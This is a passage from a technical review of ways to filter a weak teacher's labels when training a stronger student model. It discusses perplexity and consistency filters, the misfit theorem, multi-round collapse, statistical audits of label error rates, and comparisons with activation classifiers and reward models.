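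The second-stage filter matters too. When Shi and colleagues added all of the Llama student's new answers on GSM8K without checking their consistency, accuracy fell by up to 1.2 points in three of four settings and did not change in the fourth.

A perplexity cut-off would probably discard different questions than a filter on the teacher's consistency. The teacher tends to be inconsistent on questions that are hard for it, and a stronger student can often answer those, which is why the second stage can work. High perplexity partly marks questions that are hard for the student, so using the student to relabel them is much less promising. If the student does answer a discarded question consistently, the teacher's label was more likely to be wrong, and replacing it makes sense. Correct labels for questions the student can't answer are not recovered.

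### A theory that favours disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result that seems to count against any filter that rewards agreement. They call the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's labels the misfit, and show that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

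The student therefore improves on its teacher by at least as much as its predictions differ from the teacher's. The theorem applies to predicting numbers with squared error. It requires that the student can represent the true answers and that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set.

The proof is geometric, with each possible set of predictions represented as a point. Training takes the student to the point in the student's set closest to the teacher. Since this set is convex and contains the truth, the lines from that point to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

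For example, suppose the true answer to each of four questions is 10, the teacher's labels are 6, 8, 12 and 14, and the student is so simple that it can learn only one number for all four. Training takes it to the average of the labels, 10. The teacher's mean squared error is 10, the misfit is also 10, and the student's error is 0. The teacher's mistakes cancel out because the student can't copy them one by one.

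In experiments on synthetic data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the student's gain over its teacher was close to its misfit with the teacher's labels. Charikar and colleagues suggest that it may be worth looking for teachers that the student misfits more. Keeping the lowest-perplexity labels selects for less misfit, at least before training.

They don't discuss filtering labels by agreement, so the next step is an inference from their theorem. Suppose a filter keeps the two labels closest to what the student would have predicted before training:

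| Labels kept | Student after training | Teacher's error on these labels | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 and 12 (student started at 10) | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 and 8 (student started at 7) | 7 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Both filters reduce the misfit and with it the gain over the teacher. In the middle row, the student still ends up just as accurate because the remaining labels are better. In the last row, the filter removes the two labels that would have moved the student away from its initial error, and the remaining labels are no more accurate than the full set, so the student stays at 7.

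A smaller gain over the teacher is therefore not a problem in itself. A perfect filter would leave only correct labels, so the gain would be zero because there would be no errors to correct. The theorem counts against an agreement filter only when the student's initial predictions are wrong in a consistent direction, which is again the problem of shared errors.

Disagreement isn't always good, either. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one, the misfit matched the drop in accuracy. A student that lacks a fact or a rule is in much the same position, because on that point the teacher is the stronger model, even if it is smaller.

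*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. The extension still requires either convexity or a combination of many strong models, with an error term that shrinks as their number grows. Fine-tuning all the weights of one language model satisfies neither condition, so the theory gives a reason to worry about filtering by agreement but can't predict how much harm the filtering does.

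### Why plain imitation fails

Dropping surprising labels may lose information, but Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* that keeping them all and trusting the student to ignore the mistakes can't work well either. In their model, the strong student already contains many possible ways of answering. The teacher's labels show which one the supervisor wants, but they also contain the teacher's errors.

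They study a linear student that fits the labels while a penalty of strength $\eta$ pulls it back towards its original state. If $b_T$ is the teacher's bias and $b_S$ the original student's, the expected error is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_T^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_S^2,$$

plus a further term that is never negative. If both squared biases are 4, the bound is 4 with no penalty, 2 with $\eta = 1$, and close to 4 again with a very strong penalty. The student can trade the teacher's bias for its own, but no value of $\eta$ removes both.

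This is consistent with Charikar and colleagues' theorem. Somerstep and colleagues' student can represent the teacher's biased answers exactly. Without a penalty, it copies them with no misfit, so the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

One rule in the experiments, known only to the supervisor, is to answer like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon 7B replied in pirate style that it was John Wayne. This answer has the style the supervisor wants but names the wrong actor, since Paul Newman played the role.

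Somerstep and colleagues address this by having the student rewrite the labels. They put some weak labels into the student's prompt as examples, ask it to answer the remaining questions in the same way, and train it on the new answers. After this training, GPT-3.5 answered "Paul Newman" and still wrote in a pirate style. In their theoretical model, the chance that the student infers the wrong style falls exponentially with the number of examples, though more slowly when the teacher is worse.

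They compared this with two methods adapted from Burns and colleagues. One trains GPT-3.5 on the weak labels and then uses GPT-3.5 to teach GPT-4o-mini. The other trains GPT-4o-mini on two answers to every question, the teacher's and its own. GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. Averaged over four weak teachers, the scores were:

| Training data for GPT-4o-mini | TruthfulQA, content | TruthfulQA, style | AlpacaEval, content | AlpacaEval, style |
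|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten labels | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Labels passed on by GPT-3.5 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Teacher's and student's own answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

The last row is the most relevant to perplexity filtering. When the student's own answers made up half of the training data, the student kept most of its accuracy but learned much less of the style. A perplexity filter could have a similar effect for a different reason. Pirate talk raises a label's perplexity under the untrained student, so a filter that keeps the labels with the lowest perplexity would tend to keep the least pirate-like ones.

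Rewriting assumes that the student can already produce the right answer once the intended task is clear. In the shop example, the student would rewrite the correct return period of "14 days" as a fluent "30 days" unless one of the examples revealed the new policy. On maths problems, fine-tuning on rewritten labels improved GPT-3.5, while fine-tuning on the original weak labels often made it worse. GPT-4o-mini improved little even with the rewritten labels.

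### When the student keeps choosing its own lessons

A single pass of the filter discards some correct labels because the strong model assigns them high perplexity. If the trained student then scores the labels for the next round, its predictions again affect which labels it trains on, and the loss can compound.

Suppose three teachers each independently write half of their answers in a style familiar to the student. A filter that picks a familiar answer whenever one is available does so for 87.5% of questions ($1 - 0.5^3$). If the teachers never change, that share stays the same. But if they learn from the student and write 87.5% of their own answers in that style, the filter picks a familiar answer for 99.8% of questions in the next round.

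MACPO's teachers do learn from the student, so its results over several rounds are a useful check. Lyu and colleagues ran it with one, two and three teachers, and report that more teachers allowed more rounds before the student's reward scores declined. With one teacher, the scores began to fall after the second round on all three datasets. With three, they kept rising through the third round, although the last gain averaged only half a point.

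The MACPO paper's explanation is that more teachers supply more varied good answers, and that this variety protects the student from collapse, the gradual decline of a model that trains on its own output. The paper cites earlier work for this and doesn't measure how varied the answers were. The filter can't have caused the decline of the student with one teacher, because MACPO doesn't use the filter with a single teacher.

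The version that picks a teacher at random is a more informative comparison, because its average score slipped slightly in the third round while the filtered version's still rose. So there is no sign over three rounds that the filter hastened a decline. But a reward model scores one answer at a time, so answers could become much more alike without affecting the score.

Training on the student's own answers gave worse results. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the teachers' preferred answers with the student's, performance fell from the second round on. Self-rewarding peaked in its second round and lost about a point in the third. The paper also counts SPIN, another method in the comparison, as a case of collapse from self-generated data, because its average dropped from 51.62 to 46.02 in one round. SPIN is weaker evidence, though, because the paper's version trained the student to prefer the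 weak teacher's answers over its own.

Newer work on answers that a model already favours is more encouraging. The second stage of Shi and colleagues' method trains the student on answers that an earlier copy of it gave consistently, and the scores usually held up or improved. Another round with the DeepSeek models brought small gains, raising the best GSM8K score from 72.9% to 73.8% and the best MATH score from 21.8% to 22.4%, again after trying three thresholds each time. The original weak labels stayed in the training set throughout, and each round added questions that the previous one had left out, so the data became broader as well as more familiar to the student. Rerunning a perplexity filter on the same questions would not broaden the data in this way. Dang and colleagues' 2026 experiments with likely answers suggest that repeated filtering may lead to stagnation rather than collapse,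 since their largest Qwen student learned quickly from such answers and then hardly improved.

Defenders of MACPO's rule can reply that choosing among outside teachers is quite different from training a student on its own output. Even the most familiar of three answers comes from a teacher, and it may contain facts or habits that the student would never have produced. The rule also keeps one answer to every question, so it can't drop hard questions as a cut-off does.

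This reply is good for the first round, but it weakens as the teachers learn from the student, because their answers become less independent of it. Freezing the teachers would avoid that, but scores fell when Lyu and colleagues tried it. A less drastic safeguard is to choose a teacher at random for some questions in every round, so that surprising answers always have some chance of passing the filter. Bringing in a new teacher between rounds would serve the same purpose, provided it has not learned from the student.

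## Checking the filter and comparing it with other ways to select labels

A perplexity filter can keep wrong labels and discard right ones. Its scores don't show how often this happens, so someone has to check some of the labels against correct answers. Li and Cai prove a version of this limit for linear students. Suppose two teachers estimate a quantity as 12 and 14. Their estimates differ by 2 whether the true value is 13 or 20, so comparing them can't reveal an error the teachers share. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two scenarios can't be told apart without true answers. A student trained on the first teacher's labels has a squared error 3 lower than the teacher's in one scenario and 1 higher in the other.

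Fortunately, a few hundred checked labels are enough for a useful audit.

### Check a random sample by hand

One way to check the filter is to draw 200 labels at random from the unfiltered dataset and mark each one right or wrong. The person marking them shouldn't see the perplexities or the student's own answers, which could bias their judgment. If the student will train on written-out solutions, the marker should check the working as well as the final answer.

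Then sort the 200 labels by perplexity and count the correct ones at several cut-offs. Here is an invented result:

| Share kept | Labels kept | Correct | Purity | Purity with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 100% |
| 40% | 80 | 70 | 88% | 100% |
| 60% | 120 | 96 | 80% | 100% |
| 80% | 160 | 112 | 70% | 75% |
| 100% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 60% |

This filter is informative, since a useless one would leave purity near 60% in every row. Keeping 60% of the labels looks like a reasonable compromise. Keeping only 40% would raise purity by another 8 points but lose 26 more of the 120 correct labels.

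The top rows are based on few labels. The 90% figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is worth checking more of the labels that the filter would keep. As with any cut-off applied across questions, it also helps to make separate tables for easy and hard questions.

The hand checks can be wrong too. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) had a model with only 125 million parameters choose the better of two chatbot answers. When its choice contradicted the human annotators', Tao and Li judged the model's choice to be the higher-quality answer nearly half the time. So for questions of taste, two people should mark each label independently, and labels they disagree on shouldn't count as errors.

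### Read the errors and compare what is left

The next step is to read the 50 to 100 labels with the lowest perplexity and collect the wrong ones, to see whether shared errors, single mistakes among easy tokens, or stock phrases are most common. Each of these needs a different remedy, as described earlier. The labels read in this step are not a random sample, so the purity estimates should not include them.

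Then compare the kept labels with the full dataset by length, topic and difficulty. Shi and colleagues' consistency filter made their questions easier and thinned out some topics even as the labels became more accurate. An even sharper example comes from *Trust Functions*, in which Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small classifier to predict whether a weak teacher's answer is right. They applied it to 2,749 competition math problems answered by a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and kept 416 answers:

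| Difficulty of the problem | Share of all problems | Share of kept problems | Kept answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 (easiest) | 12% | 57% | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 12% | 25% | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 8% | 5% | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 35% | 9% | 19% |
| 5 to 6 (hardest) | 32% | 3% | 21% |

The last column combines the results of an automatic answer parser and a judge model. Overall, 69% of the kept answers are correct, but only about one in five is correct in the two hardest groups, which make up two thirds of the original problems.

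### Train a control student

Higher purity doesn't guarantee a better student, so the last part of the audit is to train one student on the filtered labels and another on a random subset of the same size, with identical settings. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so if the sizes weren't matched, the unfiltered student could do better just because it had more examples. A third student, trained on all the labels, shows whether filtering was worthwhile. If the budget allows, it helps to repeat each run with a few random seeds.

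If the filter favors easy questions, a random subset with the same mix of difficulty makes a better control. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, where the students had to find the best move. The scores are percentages of puzzles solved:

| Training puzzles | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random, with the classifier's mix of difficulty | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
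| Chosen by the classifier | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |

Easier puzzles account for most of the classifier's advantage with the smallest student, but none of it with the two largest. The result of a control run on a small student may therefore not hold for a large one.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also replaced the teacher's moves with the true labels on the puzzles the classifier had chosen. This changed only 5% of the labels, and the 14B student's score went from 44.1 to 43.6. Training on the same number of true labels from puzzles chosen without the classifier gave 39.9. So choosing puzzles with the classifier raised the score by several points even when every label was correct. They suggest that the chosen puzzles push the student's weights in more consistent directions. A strong chess program also rated many of the teacher's supposedly wrong moves above the official solutions, which may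 be why correcting them didn't help.

### Certify an error rate

A sample with 5% errors doesn't prove that the error rate of all the kept labels is 5%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a rule for how much to allow for chance. Suppose someone checks $n$ randomly drawn labels from those the filter would keep, and finds that a share $\hat{r}$ is wrong. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true error rate of the kept labels is at most

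$$U = \hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate exceeds the observed rate by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root in the rule.

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\log(1/\delta)$ is about 3.00. To certify at most 10% errors:

- If none of the checked labels is wrong, the square root can be as large as 0.10, which takes 150 labels.
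- If 5% are wrong, only 0.05 is left for the square root, which takes 600 labels.
- If 8% are wrong, it takes about 3,750.

If 10% or more are wrong, no number of labels is enough. Only labels that the filter would keep count toward the total. If the filter keeps 40% of labels, a random sample of the whole dataset would need about 375 labels to include 150 kept ones, so sampling directly from the kept labels requires fewer labels.

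The rule works with perplexity as well as with a classifier's scores because it uses only the number of errors. It also requires many more labels than necessary. An exact binomial calculation gives the same 10% guarantee from 29 labels if none is wrong, or from 120 if six are wrong.

#### The cut-off must come first

The guarantee holds for a cut-off fixed before anyone looks at the checked labels. If someone tries many cut-offs and takes one that passes, it may have passed by luck. The simplest correction for trying $m$ cut-offs is to replace $\delta$ with $\delta/m$. With ten cut-offs, the number of labels to check rises from 150 to 265, or from 600 to 1,060.

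Uzunoğlu and colleagues skip this correction in their demonstration. They checked 3,000 chess labels, treated every score as a possible cut-off, and aimed for an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence. The cut-off they chose kept 16% of the labels. With the correction for 3,000 candidates, no cut-off passes, because the lowest upper bound on the error rate is about 15%. The error rate on separate labels stayed below 10%, so the chosen cut-off was probably fine, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

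They suggest two remedies. One is to consider fewer cut-offs, such as 100, but on their data that would still leave the bound above 12%, because going from 3,000 candidates to 100 shrinks the square root by less than a fifth. The other is to choose the cut-off on one half of the checked labels and apply the rule to the other half. This is better, particularly with the binomial calculation.

The guarantee also applies only to the pool the checked labels came from. It covers the average error rate, so hard questions could still have many wrong labels, as in the math example above. New questions, a new teacher or a new scoring model require a new sample of checked labels.

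### What the alternatives need

Perplexity under the student is only one possible signal. The main alternatives differ in the models and data they require, and in the mistakes they let through:

| Filter keeps labels when... | Needs | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The student finds them likely | The student's token probabilities | Errors the student shares |
| The teacher finds them likely | The teacher's token probabilities | Confident mistakes by the teacher |
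| The teacher repeats them when the question is reworded | Several answers from the teacher to each question | Mistakes the teacher makes every time |
| Two teachers agree on them | A second teacher | Errors the teachers share |
| A reward model rates them highly | A reward model suited to the subject | Errors that look good to it |
| A classifier on the teacher's activations predicts that they are right | The teacher's activations and labelled questions of a related kind | Errors unlike those in its training data |

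Another method predicts which questions the student can answer and replaces the weak label instead of dropping it. It requires labelled questions from a related task and the ability to train the student.

#### The teacher's confidence and consistency

The teacher's confidence takes the least extra compute of these signals, since the teacher already computes its probabilities when it writes the labels. Plain confidence made little difference in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' knowledge test, but it became more useful when they put five worked examples before the question. This raised the score from 75.1% to 77.9% for a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student and from 85.7% to 86.5% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 student. Adding examples might also help when the student computes the scores, but the researchers didn't try that.

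Asking the teacher repeatedly works even if the teacher is a person or a model that returns only text. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, reordered the options of multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o reword math problems. They then measured how much the teacher's answers varied, using the entropy

$$S = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the teacher's answers that give answer $k$. Five identical answers have an entropy of 0. If two of the five are 10%, two are 5% and one is 2%, the entropy is about 1.05. Guo and Yang kept the half of the questions with the lowest entropy.

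On all four of Guo and Yang's datasets, the teacher's answers were less accurate at higher entropy. Students trained on filtered data beat those trained on unfiltered data in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and models, with one tie. The only loss was for a Mistral 7B student on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where accuracy fell from 50.9% to 45.8%. The filtered set in that comparison was larger than the unfiltered one because it contained several versions of each question. When Guo and Yang cut it to the same size, the loss on MMLU disappeared and filtering again won in 14 of 16 combinations, so the filter itself probably didn't cause the loss.

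Some of those gains only undid the harm from training on unfiltered labels. On a dataset of everyday moral judgments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 student scored 60.5% after training on unfiltered labels from a teacher that scored 79.0%. Training on an equal number of filtered labels raised the student's score to 80.4%. On the math problems, no student exceeded 11%, partly because the prompt asked for the answer before the explanation. Using GPT-4o to reword the problems is also an odd fit for weak supervision, since anyone with access to such a model could ask it for the answers.

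Rewording can't expose a mistake that the teacher makes every time. A capable student may still give the wrong answer a high perplexity, so the two filters could complement each other.

#### Agreement between teachers

In their knowledge test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared random selection with keeping only labels on which two teachers agree, using eight students. Selecting by agreement helped the three OLMo students by 0.2 to 2.0 points, barely helped the two smallest Qwen students and hurt the three largest Qwen students by about a point each. Agreement can favor easy questions, and Li and Cai's argument applies directly, since two teachers with the same misconception agree on the wrong labels it produces.

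#### Predicting what the student knows

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces weak labels with the student's own answers where the student expects to be right. The student first learns to predict whether it knows an answer, using a different task with known answers. On the new task, it uses its own answer when the predicted probability of knowing it is above 0.8. The method also adjusts the remaining weak labels slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

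A natural rival is Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, which needs no labelled data. It trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current prediction. These are accuracies for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student on yes-or-no questions:

| Teacher and dataset | Weak labels only | Confidence loss | Predicting what the student knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science questions | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
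| GPT-2, reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 |
| GPT-2, commonsense reading | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen 1.8B, science questions | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 |
| Qwen 1.8B, reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 1.8B, commonsense reading | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 |

In the second row, relying on the student's own predictions produced a worse student than relying on the weak teacher's labels. Perplexity filtering could have the same problem, because it also depends on the student's current predictions.

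The predictor doesn't transfer to every subject. One measure of its performance is the probability that it ranks a known question above an unknown one, where 50% is chance. After training on school science questions, it reached 89% on another science dataset but only 48% on grade-school math. Training on the math problems themselves raised the math result to only 69%.

#### Reward models

The public reward models did poorly in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' knowledge test, even though the reported score on each benchmark came from the best of three models. A 72-billion-parameter reward model built for mathematics did much better on AIME, a high-school math competition. When it selected a 1.7B teacher's answers for a 4B student, the student scored 23.3%, compared with 22.0% using the activation classifier and 22.9% using true labels. With a 4B teacher and an 8B student, the reward model's selection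 gave 27.5% and the classifier's gave 27.9%. A reward model of that size is hardly weak supervision, but it is a sensible option if a good one exists for the subject.

### The activation classifier's results

The classifier in *Trust Functions* estimates the probability that the teacher's answer is right. Its input is the teacher's last-layer hidden state at the end of the answer, which is the list of numbers from which the teacher computes its next token. The idea is that the hidden state may contain signs of a mistake that don't show in the teacher's output probabilities.

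The classifier needs labelled questions for training. In the chess experiment, these were puzzles from the same source as the unlabelled ones, and the teacher had trained on another 10,000 labelled puzzles so that it could produce legal moves. For AIME, the classifier was trained on labelled problems from an easier dataset, then used to choose among the competition problems described earlier. It doesn't transfer well between very different tasks. When it was trained on chess and tested on knowledge questions, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 56% of the time.

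It also needs a fair number of labels. In a separate chess test, that rate was 76% with 100 training examples, 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000.

On chess, all methods selected the same number of puzzles:

| Teacher | Student | Random | Teacher's log-probability | Teacher's stated confidence | Activation classifier | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | 34.7 | 37.1 | 35.2 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
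| OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B | 37.0 | 39.9 | 37.7 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 13B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 38.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Qwen 3 0.6B | 10.6 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Qwen 3 1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 17.9 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Qwen 3 4B | 27.0 | 36.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Qwen 3 8B | 33.7 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Qwen 3 14B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 33.4 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

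The classifier beats random selection for every student, and for the 14B student it beats true labels by 4 points. When each trained student became the teacher of the next, the 14B student reached 48.2, compared with 39.1 with random selection. But the larger OLMo students score 12 to 13 points lower with the classifier than with true labels, so the paper's claim of "near-lossless" results doesn't hold for them. Their scores are also barely higher with the classifier than when labels are selected by the teacher's log-probability.

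Uzunoğlu and colleagues treat the trained students as fixed in their significance tests, so the tests don't account for differences between training runs. Those differences may be large, since selecting by log-probability gained 10 points over random selection for the 4B student but only 1 point for the 1.7B student, and did worse than random selection for the 14B student.

The differences are much smaller on AIME. Here the students learned by reinforcement: they wrote their own solutions and received a reward for matching the teacher's answer. The last row is a separate test on MATH, the competition-style problems from earlier experiments:

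| Test | Teacher | Student | Untrained | Random | Teacher's log-probability | Teacher's stated confidence | Activation classifier | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen 3 1.7B | Qwen 3 4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| AIME | Qwen 3 1.7B | Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| AIME | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
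| AIME | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.5 | 27.4 | 28.4 |
| MATH | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 51.1 | 51.7 |

With the 1.7B teacher and the 8B student, random selection gains 7.1 of the 8.5 points that true labels add, so a filter has little room to do better. Qwen models are known to get better at math even when the rewards are partly meaningless, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran the Llama test to rule out that explanation for the gains. In the most impressive result in the table, random and confidence-based selection made the Llama student worse, while the classifier brought it almost to the level it reaches with true labels.

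On the knowledge questions, the classifier again beat random selection for all eight students. It scored at most 0.6 points below true labels, and for some students it scored higher.

In the knowledge and AIME experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the true answers to count how many labels the teacher had got right, and chose how many to keep based on that count. This makes every method look better than it would in practice, where the number would have to be estimated from a checked sample.

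### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests the student's perplexity. The log-probability in the tables is the teacher's, which measures how sure the teacher was of its own answer. A teacher can be sure and wrong on a question that the student could answer easily, so the weak results for the teacher's confidence are little evidence of how well the student's perplexity would work. No published comparison seems to include the student's perplexity with these alternatives.

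The two models' accuracy on the knowledge questions gives a rough estimate of how many kept labels would be correct. The Qwen teacher was right on 52.6% of the questions and the untrained 14B student on 79.4%. The estimate assumes that the filter keeps a label when it matches the student's first choice, and that the student is equally accurate whether or not the teacher was right. If both models choose at random among the three wrong options when they are both wrong, 93% of the kept labels are correct. If they instead pick the same wrong option 60% of the time, as Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard, 88% are correct. The activation classifier achieved about 98% with this teacher, but it learned from around 100,000 labelled questions, while the perplexity filter would have had none.

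That estimate depends on its assumptions, and long answers would probably be harder. Anyone who has done the audit can replace the estimate with a measurement for little extra work. They can use the 200 labels they have already checked to tabulate purity against retention for each signal, and then only the best two or three signals need a training run.

### Which method to use

These recommendations combine the results above with those from earlier sections, and each assumes that the audit comes first:

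| Situation | Method to try |
|---|---|
| A program can check the answers, as with arithmetic or code that has tests | Check every label and drop those that fail |
| Several weak teachers, no labelled data, and a student that knows the subject | The lowest-perplexity answer to each question, with a randomly chosen teacher as the control |
| One weak teacher, no labelled data, and a student that knows the subject | Separate perplexity cut-offs for groups of similar questions |
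| A student that knows little more than the teacher about the questions | The teacher's consistency across reworded questions |
| Labels that contain new facts, rules or preferences that the student lacks | The teacher's consistency, or no filter |
| Thousands of labelled questions of a related kind, and access to the teacher's activations | The activation classifier |
| Labelled questions of a related kind, but no access to the teacher's activations | A classifier of what the student knows, after testing it on the new subject |
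| A strong reward model built for the subject | The reward model, with random selection as the control |
| A teacher that is already right about 90% of the time | All the labels, unless a filtered student beats one trained on everything |
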